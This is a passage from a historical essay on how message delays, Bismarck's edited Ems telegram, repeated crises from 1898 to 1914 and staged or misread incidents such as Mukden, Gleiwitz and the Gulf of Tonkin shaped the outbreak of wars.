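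Wilkes first meant to seize the *Trent* and take it to a prize court, which ruled on captured ships. His lieutenant objected that this would leave their own ship short of crew and inconvenience the passengers, so Wilkes removed the envoys and let the *Trent* go. On 12 November, before anyone in London knew of the seizure, the British government's lawyers advised on a hypothetical case much like it. They thought an American warship could take a British mail steamer to a prize court, but could not remove the envoys and let the ship go, as Wilkes had done.

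An Atlantic cable had worked for a few weeks in 1858 and then failed, so the two governments depended on steamers.

| Message | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| News of the seizure, to London | 8 November (the day of the seizure) | 27 November |
| American statement that Wilkes had no orders, to London | End of November | Mid-December |
| British demand, to Washington | 1 December | 18 December |
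| American agreement to release the envoys, to London | 26 December | 8 January |

Northern newspapers celebrated the capture, and on 2 December Congress voted to thank Wilkes. An American visitor in London wrote that 999 people in 1,000 would vote for immediate war. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, thought that the US secretary of state, William Seward, might have planned the incident as an insult. Seward had not planned it, but when the British foreign secretary, Lord Russell, asked the American minister on 29 November what the US government intended, the minister had no information.

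Russell drafted a demand for the envoys' release and an apology. On 30 November Queen Victoria asked Prince Albert to review it. He thought the draft too harsh and suggested that Britain express the hope that Captain Wilkes had acted without instructions or had misunderstood them, and its confidence that the United States would offer redress of its own accord. The cabinet adopted these suggestions but kept the demand, and gave Washington seven days to answer before the British minister there, Lord Lyons, was to leave. Albert's changes let the American government comply by disowning Wilkes's action, without having to retreat from a policy of its own.

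Russell also told Lyons privately to let Seward know what was in the note before delivering it, and to be "rather easy about the apology" if the prisoners went free. Britain sent about 11,000 troops across the Atlantic in December, an expensive way to show that it was serious. France told Washington that it supported the British demand, so the United States could not hope to divide the two powers.

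Opinion in the North had shifted by the time the note arrived. Lawyers had begun to doubt that the seizure was legal, and several newspapers had noted its resemblance to the impressment Americans fought against in 1812. In mid-December a congressman proposed that the country uphold the capture as a matter of honour, and the House voted 109 to 16 to send his motion to a committee. Lyons told Seward the terms on 19 December but did not formally deliver the note until 23 December, which gave the Americans four extra days.

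On 26 December, Seward agreed to release the envoys. He argued that Wilkes could lawfully stop the ship but should have taken it to a prize court, and that the United States was only applying to itself the principle it had long urged on Britain. Abraham Lincoln had said early on that if Britain protested, giving up the men would bind Britain to the American view of neutral rights. The United States made no formal apology, and Britain did not insist on one.

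### Would a cable have caused a war?

The dates allow a rough test of Nickles's argument. The British government sent its demand four days after hearing of the seizure, and the Americans answered eight days after receiving it. Wilkes's report reached Washington by wire on 15 November. With a working cable, London could have had the news on 16 November and sent its demand on 20 November. At the same pace, Washington would have had to answer by 28 November. Lincoln would then have had to give up the prisoners while newspapers were still celebrating their capture and Congress was preparing to praise Wilkes.

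With a cable, Russell could have asked Seward within a day whether Wilkes had acted on orders, and a truthful answer would have weakened Palmerston's suspicion of a plot. But Albert's wording already allowed for that answer, so Britain lost little by not having it. The extra month without a cable made it much easier for Lincoln to back down.

Lincoln might have given way in November too. The Union was already fighting one war, and his treasury secretary, Salmon Chase, found the release galling but thought the economy required it. Both reasons for peace would have applied even if news had crossed the Atlantic faster. Washington already needed a settlement, and the delay probably made accepting one less damaging to its leaders.

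### The Ems telegram, 1870

Spain had been looking for a king since a revolution in 1868. On 19 June 1870 Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern-Sigmaringen, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia, agreed to take the throne. The Spanish government planned to have parliament elect him before France could object. According to TheArticle, an error in a telegram spoiled the plan. The Spanish negotiator wired that he would be back by 26 June, but a cipher clerk mistakenly changed the date to 9 July. Parliament would not wait that long in the summer heat and adjourned until November. Calling it back meant explaining why, and the news reached Paris on 3 July.

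French ministers did not want Hohenzollerns on two of France's borders, so they demanded that Wilhelm make Leopold withdraw. Wilhelm had never much liked Leopold's candidacy. On 12 July Leopold's father renounced the Spanish throne on his son's behalf, giving France what it had asked for without a war.

That evening the French foreign minister, the Duc de Gramont, telegraphed Count Benedetti, the ambassador to Prussia, with a further demand that Wilhelm promise never again to consent to the candidacy. TheArticle attributes this to a wish to humiliate Prussia. Gramont also had a problem at home, because he had threatened Prussia in a public speech on 6 July and had no Prussian concession to show for it. The withdrawal had come from Leopold's father. There was some reason to ask for a guarantee, since Leopold had turned the crown down earlier and then changed his mind.

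Benedetti approached King Wilhelm on 13 July at Ems, a spa town where the king was on holiday. Heinrich Abeken, an official with the king, reported the encounter by telegram to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, in Berlin. The telegram, marked urgent, left Ems at 3:10 in the afternoon, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Ems Dispatch, Original (Pages 1 and 2) (July 13, 1870)*. Bismarck published a shortened version. Both texts survive and appear in the same collection's *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)*.

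| | Abeken's telegram | Bismarck's published text |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Wilhelm refused the guarantee "somewhat severely" and explained that he had no news from the prince yet | The demand only, with no sign that the two men had talked |
| Why Wilhelm would not see Benedetti again | Word had since come from the prince, and Benedetti's demand made another meeting unwise | Wilhelm "thereupon" refused, directly after the demand |
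| The message an aide took to Benedetti | The prince had confirmed the withdrawal, and Wilhelm had nothing more to say | Wilhelm had nothing more to say |

Bismarck added an opening clause saying that Spain had officially informed France of the withdrawal, although he claimed in his *Memoirs* (1906), written in old age, that he had only struck out words "without adding or altering anything". Abeken had mentioned only that Benedetti heard the news early "by way of Paris and Madrid". The new opening made the French demand look more unreasonable, because France already had official word that the candidacy was over. The cuts changed the message more, because Abeken had described a discussion that might continue and Bismarck's version made it appear to be ending. General Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, was at the table when Bismarck read out the new version and, by Bismarck's account, remarked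 that the original had "sounded like a parley".

Bismarck planned the distribution as carefully as the text. He sent it to the newspapers and the Prussian embassies so that the news would reach Paris before midnight, less than nine hours after Abeken's telegram left Ems. German readers thought the French ambassador had pestered their elderly king, and French readers thought the king had snubbed him. The French cabinet decided to mobilise on 14 July, the legislature voted money for war the next day, and France declared war on 19 July, seven days after the withdrawal. The British demand of 1861 had taken more than twice as long to cross the Atlantic.

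TheArticle suggests that slower procedures might have kept the peace. Wilhelm would have written to Bismarck, who would have travelled to Ems to draft a careful reply with him. This is plausible as far as the king is concerned. He was 73 and did not want war, and the telegraph let Bismarck publish in his name, with his permission, before he could see the wording.

The edited Ems telegram is not a very convincing explanation of the war. Bismarck wrote that he thought Prussia had to fight or accept defeat without a battle, and that he wanted France to be the attacker. Without the telegram, he would probably have looked for another pretext, although he may have exaggerated his own cunning in hindsight. The French government had also made its fatal demand before it saw any edited text. It was not relying on Bismarck for its facts, because Benedetti had telegraphed his own accounts from Ems, which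 reported no insult. French ministers did not change course when they received these.

The edited telegram escalated the dispute by putting public pressure on the French government. Crowds in Paris were calling for war, and ministers who had already promised to be firm would have had to explain why they were ignoring a widely reported insult.

### When delay helps and when it harms

In 1812 the late message was a concession, which had to arrive before Congress voted on war. The slow message in 1861 was a demand, and Washington's seven days to answer began only on delivery, so the weeks at sea did not use up any of that time. Delay is therefore most likely to calm a dispute when neither side plans to act before the message arrives and anger is fading faster than the two sides are preparing to fight. It is most dangerous when an offer or explanation is on its way to a government that has already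 set a date for its decision.

Delay also does harm when it affects only one party, because the others can commit themselves to terms that party has not approved, as happened in 1853. When a government wants war, delay does little to prevent it. Slower post in July 1870 would have given Wilhelm more control over Bismarck, but Bismarck would still have wanted war.

Governments could create some delay even with a telegraph, as Lyons did by holding back a note he had already received. The French cabinet could have waited four days in July 1870, as Lyons had waited in December 1861. But the Paris newspapers already had the story, and Gramont had told the legislature a week earlier what France would do if Prussia refused. Of Nickles's three points, public anger therefore explains most about 1870, because it made waiting politically risky for ministers.

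## 1898 to 1914: repeated crises and the cost of giving way

Between 1898 and 1914 the same few European governments confronted one another in a series of crises. Until the last one, the great powers avoided war among themselves because at least one gave way. Ministers remembered who had retreated, and this affected their next decisions. Political scientists have since used statistics to test whether repeated crises make war more likely. The crises of these years show how they could, though the first one made war less likely.

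### Fashoda, 1898

Britain had occupied Egypt since 1882, and French colonial politicians hoped a post on the upper Nile would help them force the British out. In 1896 France sent Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand across Africa from the Atlantic coast with about a dozen Frenchmen and 120 West African soldiers. A second expedition was supposed to meet him from the Ethiopian side but never arrived. On 10 July 1898 Marchand reached Fashoda, a ruined Egyptian fort in a swamp.

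Sir Herbert Kitchener arrived on 19 September with five gunboats and 1,500 men. He had just defeated the army that ruled Sudan and was reconquering the country in the name of Egypt's ruler. He wore an Egyptian uniform and asked to raise the Egyptian flag rather than the British one. Marchand agreed on condition that the flag did not decide who owned the place, and both officers waited for instructions.

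Kitchener's messages went down the Nile to the telegraph and on to London, but Marchand had no quick route of his own. The French government therefore heard about its expedition from the British, and the foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, needed British help to message Marchand. Kitchener reported that the French were short of supplies. One of Marchand's officers denied this, but he travelled through Cairo and reached Paris only in late October, about a month after Kitchener's report. Delcassé said that the British had soldiers and the French had only arguments. The delay probably did not change the outcome, because even a well-supplied garrison of 132 men could not have held the fort, and the Royal Navy was much stronger than the French fleet.

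Britain refused to bargain until Marchand left, and on 3 November the French government ordered him out. It presented the withdrawal as its own decision, made after studying the question. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, helped by telling a London banquet that France had concluded Fashoda was of no value to it. Marchand went home through Ethiopia to avoid travelling down the Nile through British-held territory. Few people in France believed the official account, and many were furious.

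Even so, the retreat did not make the next dispute with Britain harder to settle. Delcassé wanted British friendship in case of a war with Germany, and in 1904 the two countries settled their main colonial quarrels in the Entente Cordiale. Britain had wanted the Nile valley and made no larger demands after securing it, so France had less reason to fear giving it up than Finland had to fear giving up islands to Stalin. Fashoda later became a test case for theories of audience costs.

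### Morocco, 1905 to 1906

In the 1904 agreement Britain accepted French influence in Morocco, and France stopped opposing the British in Egypt. Neither had consulted Germany. On 31 March 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier and declared support for the sultan's independence. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, then demanded an international conference and threatened war. He was bluffing, but the French prime minister, Maurice Rouvier, would not risk war. Delcassé, who had opposed a conference, resigned in June, and France agreed to attend on 1 July.

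Germany gave way in turn at the conference, held in the Spanish town of Algeciras from January to April 1906. Of the thirteen countries there, only Austria-Hungary supported Germany. The terms left the sultan formally independent and put French and Spanish officers in charge of his port police under a Swiss inspector. Germany could therefore claim that Morocco remained an international question, while France kept most of its influence there.

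French and British leaders concluded that Germany had tried to break their agreement and might try again, and their armies began to discuss fighting together. German leaders saw those talks as part of an attempt to encircle their country. This was a spiral, although Bülow's threat had given the French and British good reason to worry. Wilhelm resented the humiliation and was determined not to back down a second time.

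### Bosnia, 1908 to 1909

Austria-Hungary had governed Bosnia and Herzegovina since 1878, though the provinces still legally belonged to the Ottoman sultan. In September 1908 the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Count Aehrenthal, met his Russian counterpart, Alexander Izvolsky. They agreed that Russia would tolerate an annexation and Austria-Hungary would support letting Russian warships through the Turkish straits, but they left no joint record and later disputed the timing. Aehrenthal announced the annexation in October, before Izvolsky had obtained anything from the other powers, and Izvolsky said Aehrenthal had cheated him.

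Serbia, which wanted the provinces itself, called up troops and demanded compensation. In March 1909 Germany asked Russia to say yes or no to the annexation, and said it would let events take their course if Russia refused. Russia had not recovered from its defeat by Japan four years earlier, so it said yes. Serbia gave way on 31 March, declaring that the annexation had not harmed its rights and promising to live as a good neighbour.

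The Ottoman government received money and could treat the loss as a sale, but Russia got nothing for its consent. German diplomats said they had offered Izvolsky a way out. Russian newspapers called the episode a diplomatic Tsushima, after the naval battle in which Japan destroyed a Russian fleet. Leaders in Berlin and Vienna concluded that Russia would retreat if Germany firmly backed Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders decided that they must not retreat like that again, and rebuilt their army. In 1914, Austria-Hungary quoted the Serbian promise as evidence that Serbia had broken its word.

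### Agadir, 1911

French troops marched to the Moroccan capital, Fez, in the spring of 1911, officially to protect the sultan from rebels. Germany thought this broke the Algeciras agreement and sent a gunboat, the *Panther*, to the port of Agadir. The German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, then asked for nearly all of the French Congo as compensation. On 21 July David Lloyd George, the British finance minister, warned in a speech that Britain would not let others ignore its interests.

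In November Germany accepted French control of Morocco in return for less of the French Congo than it had demanded. Fearon's model would lead us to expect such a trade, but politicians in both countries attacked it as a surrender. The German colonial secretary resigned, and the French prime minister, Joseph Caillaux, who had negotiated without his foreign minister's knowledge, lost office in January 1912. German leaders blamed Britain for the poor result and expanded the army and navy, while Britain and France planned to share naval duties.

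### How a retreat affects the next bargain

The worked example helps to explain why a retreat that is sensible at the time can still cause a war later. A government that sees only a one-in-five chance that its rival is weak makes the high offer of 45. After seeing the rival retreat in another dispute, it raises its estimate to three in five. The low offer is now worth 77, against 65 for the high one, so the government switches to the low offer.

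But the retreat also led the rival to rearm, and it would now lose only 10 in a war. It expects 45 from fighting, so it rejects the low offer of 5. The first government would have been right to make that offer if the rival had not changed since the earlier crisis. Russia after 1909 fits this pattern well. France after Fashoda does not, because it stopped competing for the Nile instead of preparing for another attempt.

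### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Serbian officers had helped arm the assassins. Many people in other capitals expected the crisis to pass. Ole Holsti's *The 1914 Case* (1965) quotes a prediction to that effect by the head of the British Foreign Office.

Leaders in Vienna wanted to deal with Serbia by force but needed German protection against Russia. On 5 and 6 July Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary decided. Count Hoyos, the diplomat who had gone to Berlin for help, thought time was working against his country, and so did the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf. According to Holsti, Conrad thought that the odds had been good in 1912 and 1913 but that war was now "a sheer gamble". This is the commitment problem that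 Powell traces to shifts in power.

Austria-Hungary then waited more than two weeks. Its ministers wanted the French president to finish his visit to St Petersburg first, so that he and the tsar could not plan a response together. They delivered their demands to Serbia on the evening of 23 July, as the president was leaving by sea, and gave it 48 hours to answer. They expected Serbia to refuse. On 25 July Serbia accepted most of the demands but would not let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on its soil. The Austro-Hungarian envoy in Belgrade left at once.

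On the same day, the tsar approved plans to mobilise four military districts and the Black Sea fleet, and added the words "and Baltic" by hand. According to a history that Holsti quotes, none of his ministers pointed out that the Baltic fleet threatened Germany rather than Austria-Hungary. Wilhelm was worried enough about Russian torpedo boats in the Baltic to order his fleet home from Norway.

Wilhelm read the Serbian reply on the morning of 28 July and wrote that "every reason for war drops away". He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and stop there until Serbia kept its promises. This "Halt in Belgrade" might have let both sides save face, since Austria-Hungary could have claimed a victory and Russia could have said that it had saved Serbia. But Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia around midday, and Bethmann Hollweg did not send the idea to Vienna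 until that night. He left out Wilhelm's opinion that there was no longer any reason for war, and told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany was holding its ally back.

On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned the German ambassador that Britain might have to intervene if France became involved. Bethmann Hollweg had hoped Britain would stay out, and early on 30 July he urged Vienna to accept mediation. Later that day the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, nephew of the general of the same name in 1870, told Vienna to mobilise against Russia and promised that Germany would mobilise too.

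Russian generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. The tsar ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm, and gave it again the next day. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, passed the second order to the army's chief of staff, then told him to smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. The German war plan began with an attack on France through Belgium, and Britain entered the war on 4 August.

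| Message | What had already happened | Was it too late? |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm's "Halt in Belgrade", sent to Vienna on the night of 28 July | Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia | Too late to prevent the declaration, but the army needed two more weeks before it could invade |
| Grey's warning, 29 July | Germany had supported Austria-Hungary for over three weeks | Too late to affect that promise, but soon enough to change Bethmann Hollweg's mind |
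| Wilhelm's telegram to the tsar, 29 July | The tsar had ordered general mobilisation | In time, but it stopped him for only a day |
| Bethmann Hollweg's appeal for mediation, early on 30 July | Austro-Hungarian guns had shelled Belgrade | In time to stop an invasion, but Moltke contradicted it the same day |

Bethmann Hollweg caused most of the delay to Wilhelm's proposal, which he had for much of a day, and he also changed its meaning. A faster telegraph would not have corrected the change in meaning or stopped Moltke from sending his own message.

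The generals' belief in attacking first made every hour seem important. Van Evera (1984) argues in *Cult of the Offensive* that European armies ignored what recent wars had shown about the power of modern defences. Alfred von Schlieffen, who wrote Germany's war plan, thought attack was the best defence. Holsti notes that no country in 1914 could cripple another with a sudden blow, but in the last week before the war, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would. An imaginary first-strike advantage can eliminate the bargaining range as effectively as a real one. Jervis (1988) describes the related danger that leaders will decide war is inevitable and that only striking first can limit the damage.

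### What Holsti measured

Holsti studied how the stress of the crisis affected decision-makers, using the published diplomatic papers of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia from 27 June to 4 August 1914. Coders recorded what leaders wrote about hostility, time, and the choices open to themselves, their allies and their enemies. The reported agreement between coders was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

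He divided the crisis into twelve periods containing roughly equal amounts of text, so the periods at the end covered much less time. To measure time pressure, he ranked the periods by how often leaders treated time as important. He then tested whether those from 29 July onwards ranked higher than the earlier ones.

Holsti used perceived hostility as a sign of stress. It rose sharply in the last week of the 1914 crisis, and leaders wrote more often about running out of time. The volume of messages also grew, although Holsti could not say exactly how many it would take to overload a foreign ministry. Leaders tended to describe their own side as having no choice and their enemies as free to stop. Wilhelm told the tsar that Russia could still prevent the disaster, and he also thought Britain could calm the crisis at once by refusing to help Russia and France. Grey thought mediation could begin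 as soon as Germany agreed to "press the button".

Leaders had good reason to write this way even if they did not believe it, since it blamed someone else. Holsti compared the full collection with papers meant only for each government's inner circle, including Wilhelm's marginal notes, and found no important difference. He later compared the hostility scores with share prices, gold movements and wheat futures. These checks make it less likely that he was only measuring propaganda.

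It is harder to show that stress distorted anyone's judgement. Armies were mobilising in the last week, so leaders had good reason to see more hostility and feel short of time. Twelve periods from one crisis are also a small sample, and each period was partly a reaction to the one before. George (1986) says in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* that moderate stress can improve performance while severe stress harms it, but that the point where it becomes harmful differs between people and tasks. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from students, who have much less experience than foreign ministers.

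Comparisons with crises that ended peacefully are more useful. Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, measured how far leaders' messages recognised several sides of a question and connected them. Leaders wrote less complex messages in crises that ended in war. Complexity fell as the 1914 crisis neared its climax, but rose as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 neared its own. Simpler messages may have helped cause the war in 1914, or leaders may have written more simply because they had already decided to fight.

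*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) compared British and German newspapers and diplomatic papers from 1914. Writers exaggerated the other side's interest in power when summarising its statements, and played down their own side's. The result was similar to Bismarck's editing of the Ems telegram, but required no planning.

Another model, from *Hostility in Diplomatic Communications* (McClure, Zinnes and Zinnes, 1967), gives memories of earlier crises little role. It assumes that the hostility a leader perceives depends only on what he perceived just before and on the latest messages he received. In this model, the Russian retreat of 1909 could affect July 1914 only through how suspicious leaders already were when the crisis began. The model cannot explain why German leaders expected Russia to retreat again, because they based that expectation on the 1909 retreat itself.

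### Was 1914 a minor dispute?

In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had knowingly risked a European war to expand its power. He later claimed that its leaders had been preparing for one since a meeting in December 1912, where Moltke had said that war was unavoidable and the sooner the better. On this view, the murder in Sarajevo was a pretext, and better communication would have made little difference. In 1941 the sociologist Theodore Abel had argued more generally that governments decided on war by calculation, long before the fighting began, and that emotional tension never caused the decision. Holsti cites Abel's argument against his own hypotheses.

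In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spread responsibility more widely. He described leaders in several capitals who took risks without understanding how others would react, and gave more attention than Fischer did to Serbia's links with the assassins and Russia's early mobilisation. Misperception matters much more in this account. Critics reply that it makes the German promise of early July look too much like one mistake among many.

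The evidence from July supports parts of both accounts. Austria-Hungary's leaders wrote demands they expected Serbia to refuse and rejected a reply that accepted most of them, which by the earlier tests suggests a pretext. The evidence on Germany is less clear. Bethmann Hollweg changed course after Grey's warning, which suggests that he had misjudged Britain, but he had already pretended to support mediation once and may again have been trying to avoid blame. Holsti also cites research concluding that German leaders knew they could not win a war on two fronts. If so, it is less likely that they had long planned the war, but part of the evidence is the memoir of Admiral Tirpitz, who published it after the defeat and had strong reason to blame the civilian leaders.

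A stronger reason for leaving 1914 out of a history of minor disputes is that many leaders in Vienna did not consider the quarrel with Serbia minor. Austria-Hungary ruled millions of South Slavs, whom Serbia hoped to unite with its own people, and these leaders thought their state would not survive unless they stopped Serbia. They may have exaggerated the danger, and the war destroyed the empire they were trying to save.

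Serbia itself mattered far too little to Germany, France and Britain to justify a European war. Russia cared more, but mainly because it might lose its influence in the Balkans and its reputation as an ally if it backed down there a second time. The war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia does not count as escalation from a minor dispute. Its spread to the rest of Europe counts only in part, because by 1914 the other governments were also fighting over their alliances and over what they would lose by retreating again.

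## 1931 to 1964: incidents used as pretexts

Austria-Hungary's leaders wanted to deal with Serbia by force, and the murder in Sarajevo gave them a pretext. The murder was real, but governments have also used incidents they staged, enlarged or misread.

A government that has already decided to use force still benefits from a pretext because it needs other people to cooperate. Its public has to supply soldiers and taxes, its allies may have promised help only if it is attacked, and neutral states can choose whether to trade with it or punish it. The Pact of Paris added a legal reason in 1928. Most governments, including those of Japan, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, joined the pact and gave up war as a means of policy, but they kept the right to defend themselves. A government that wanted to use force therefore needed an attack it could cite to claim self-defence.

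### Staged attacks

On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army that guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, north-eastern China, set off a small explosion on the line near the city of Mukden. A train passed over the damaged track soon afterwards. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked a nearby barracks and held Mukden by morning.

The officers were also forcing their own government to act. Ministers in Tokyo had heard rumours of a plot, and the army sent a general to Mukden to restrain the plotters. He arrived on the evening of 18 September, let them take him to a restaurant, and had not delivered his message when the charge exploded. He sympathised with them and probably delayed the message on purpose. After that, ministers could order the troops back only by disowning a victory that newspapers were celebrating.

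China appealed to the League of Nations, which was supposed to settle such disputes. On 25 September Japan told the League's Council that it had withdrawn most of its troops to the railway zone, although its troops had occupied towns far from Mukden. In a resolution put to the vote on 24 October, the League of Nations (1931) recalled Japan's promise to continue withdrawing as the safety of Japanese citizens became assured. Japan could always say that its citizens were not yet safe. By March 1932 it had another justification for the occupation, that it was supporting the independence of a new state called Manchukuo.

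A League commission under Lord Lytton investigated, but it reported only in September 1932, a year after the explosion, and by then Japan controlled most of Manchuria. The commission concluded that the Japanese action of 18 September was not legitimate self-defence, according to *After the Enquiry the Lytton Report*. The League refused to recognise Manchukuo, and Japan left the League in 1935, as the Library of Congress records.

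Alfred Naujocks, an officer in the Nazi security police, said under oath after the war that his chief, Reinhard Heydrich, ordered him on about 10 August 1939 to fake a Polish raid on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border (*Statement Alfred Naujocks*). Heydrich wanted evidence of Polish attacks for the foreign press and for propaganda at home. Naujocks waited in Gleiwitz with a handful of men until Heydrich telephoned a code word at noon on 31 August. That evening they seized the station so that a Polish speaker could broadcast a call to fight the Germans, and they left behind the body of a prisoner. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

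Naujocks was a prisoner with good reason to stress that he had obeyed orders. But Hitler had told his army in April to be ready to attack Poland from 1 September, which also supports the case that the incidents were a pretext. The staged incidents had little effect abroad, and Britain and France declared war two days after the invasion.

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, including islands in the Gulf of Finland, and Finland refused. On 26 November the Soviet government said that Finnish guns had shelled the border village of Mainila and killed four soldiers. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Finland to pull its troops back 20 to 25 kilometres. The Finns replied that their guns were out of range and that their border guards had seen the shots come from the Soviet side. Finland offered a joint inquiry and proposed that both armies withdraw.

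The two countries had a non-aggression treaty, so it mattered legally which of them was to blame. Molotov renounced the treaty on 28 November, claiming that Finland had broken it, and Soviet troops invaded on 30 November. Within days he recognised a Finnish communist government that the Soviet Union had just set up, and told the League that his country was not at war with Finland. The Russian historian Pavel Aptekar later found no sign of the four deaths in the records of the Soviet regiment at Mainila.

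### A missing soldier at the Marco Polo Bridge

Japan kept troops near Beijing under a 1901 treaty. On the night of 7 July 1937 a Japanese company was training by the Marco Polo Bridge, south-west of the city, when its men heard shots and found that one soldier was missing. Their officers demanded to search the walled town of Wanping, and the Chinese garrison refused. The missing man soon returned unharmed, but the Japanese still wanted to enter the town. Both sides brought up more men and were fighting by dawn, though nobody has established who fired first.

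Local commanders agreed on a truce, and on 11 July Chinese representatives signed terms that included an apology. On the same day the Japanese cabinet approved reinforcements. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader, was also moving divisions north, and warned that if China lost the bridge, Beijing would become a second Mukden. Each government saw the other's reinforcements as a sign that the truce was a trick. Heavy fighting broke out again in late July, and the war lasted until 1945.

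Most of the evidence suggests that nobody in Tokyo planned the 1937 Marco Polo Bridge incident. Ishiwara Kanji, one of the main planners of the Mukden explosion, was by then on the army's general staff and argued against sending troops. He expected a long war in China that would leave Japan weaker against the Soviet Union. Other officers and ministers thought a short campaign would win concessions in northern China. The missing soldier had stopped mattering on the first night, but they used the clash that followed as a pretext for the campaign.

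### The Gulf of Tonkin

In August 1964 American leaders went further into the Vietnam War after a reported attack that almost certainly never took place. They did not stage the incident, and many of them seem to have believed the report. Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, reconstructed the events from intercepted North Vietnamese messages in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. The agency kept his study secret until December 2005, when it released more than 140 documents on the incident (National Security Archive, *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts*, 2005).

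The United States was supporting South Vietnam against communist rebels backed by North Vietnam. South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the North Vietnamese coast under an American plan, and on the night of 30 July 1964 they attacked the island of Hon Me. The US destroyer *Maddox* was collecting intelligence along the same coast. Different officers ran the two operations, and Washington did not expect North Vietnam to connect them, but North Vietnamese commanders did. On 2 August three of their torpedo boats chased the *Maddox*.

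The North Vietnamese may not have meant to fight that afternoon. Naval headquarters in Haiphong wrote an order at 12:03 telling the boats not to attack by day, but its operators were still transmitting it at 14:03. Six minutes later another base sent a message written at 14:00, which was probably the order to attack. Hanyok suggests that the boats' commander followed the message with the later time on it. The *Maddox* fired first, with three warning shots that the US government never reported. American planes helped drive off the boats, and the destroyer's only damage was a bullet hole. President Lyndon Johnson sent a protest but did not retaliate. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought a miscalculation or an impulsive local commander might explain the attack.

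A second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, joined the *Maddox*, and the commandos shelled another radar station on the night of 3 August. The next evening an American listening post in South Vietnam warned the destroyers of a possible attack because its operators had intercepted an order to prepare boats for "military operations". The order named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase could also mean a voyage. Analysts in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling, but they gave their report a lower priority and issued it two hours after the destroyers stopped shooting. The North Vietnamese navy in fact spent the night trying to tow home the boats damaged on 2 August.

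In the dark, the destroyers' crews saw brief contacts on their radar and opened fire. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds. The crews reported over two dozen torpedoes, but almost all were echoes from their own ships' rudders. Pilots overhead found no boats. Within an hour of the last shots, the patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, reported "many doubts" about the action, although he still thought it had begun with an attempted ambush.

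By 2 p.m. in Washington, less than three hours after the shooting ended, Johnson had approved air strikes on North Vietnam. At 2:33 p.m. NSA issued a translation in which a North Vietnamese sender claimed to have shot down two planes and "sacrificed" two ships. McNamara and the military chiefs treated the translation as their best evidence. It came too late to explain Johnson's approval, but it helped them dismiss Herrick's doubts before the planes took off.

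NSA's analysts were unsure whether the message described 2 August or 4 August. They settled on 4 August because they had intercepted the message during the supposed battle, a choice Hanyok compares to tossing a coin. He also found that NSA's translation combined two separate messages and that the original Vietnamese text had disappeared. In later summaries the agency left out nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts, including those about the towing. Hanyok thinks the people responsible wanted to support the Navy's account, but he found no conspiracy to invent evidence.

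Some witnesses never accepted that they had been shooting at nothing. Proceedings (2010), a US naval magazine, describes two pilots who saw gun flashes on the water near the destroyers. Inside NSA the argument was mainly about the agency's own conduct. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director found Hanyok's case against a second attack convincing but disputed other parts of his study. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

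On 7 August Congress authorised Johnson to use force in South-East Asia, with only two senators voting against. His officials had drafted such a resolution months earlier, and by June they had a plan that included bombing 98 targets in North Vietnam. The air strikes of 5 August can be explained as a response to an attack that Johnson believed had happened. The reported attack looks more like a pretext for the resolution, because he had already wanted one and it let him do far more than protect two ships.

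### Demands written to be refused

A government can also create a grievance by making demands its rival is bound to refuse, as Austria-Hungary did in July 1914. Hitler created one in 1939 with terms that sounded moderate. On 29 August he demanded that a Polish envoy with full powers reach Berlin by the end of the next day. Around midnight on 30 August his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, read sixteen proposals aloud to the British ambassador, refused to give him a copy, and said they had lapsed because no envoy had come. German radio then broadcast them as an offer Poland had rejected. Hitler's interpreter later recalled him saying he had needed an alibi, especially with the German people.

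*Between Peace and War* (Lebow 2020) describes "justification of hostility" crises, in which leaders decide on war first. They then stir up public anger and make impossible demands, which they try to present as legitimate while denying their real intentions. When the other side refuses, they cite the refusal as their reason for war.

Lebow's study of 27 historical cases includes two other classes of crisis. A spinoff crisis grows out of a war or dispute with someone else. In 1915 a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing 128 Americans, and Germany's war with Britain led to a crisis with the United States. In a brinkmanship crisis, one side deliberately creates a confrontation and expects the other to back down, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Concessions or a face-saving formula may work in both classes because neither side wants a war, but they are unlikely to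 work on leaders who have already decided to fight.

The same crisis can belong to different classes for different governments. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary was looking for a justification for war, while Germany, on one reading, was practising brinkmanship and expected Russia to back down as it had in 1909.

### Tests for a pretext

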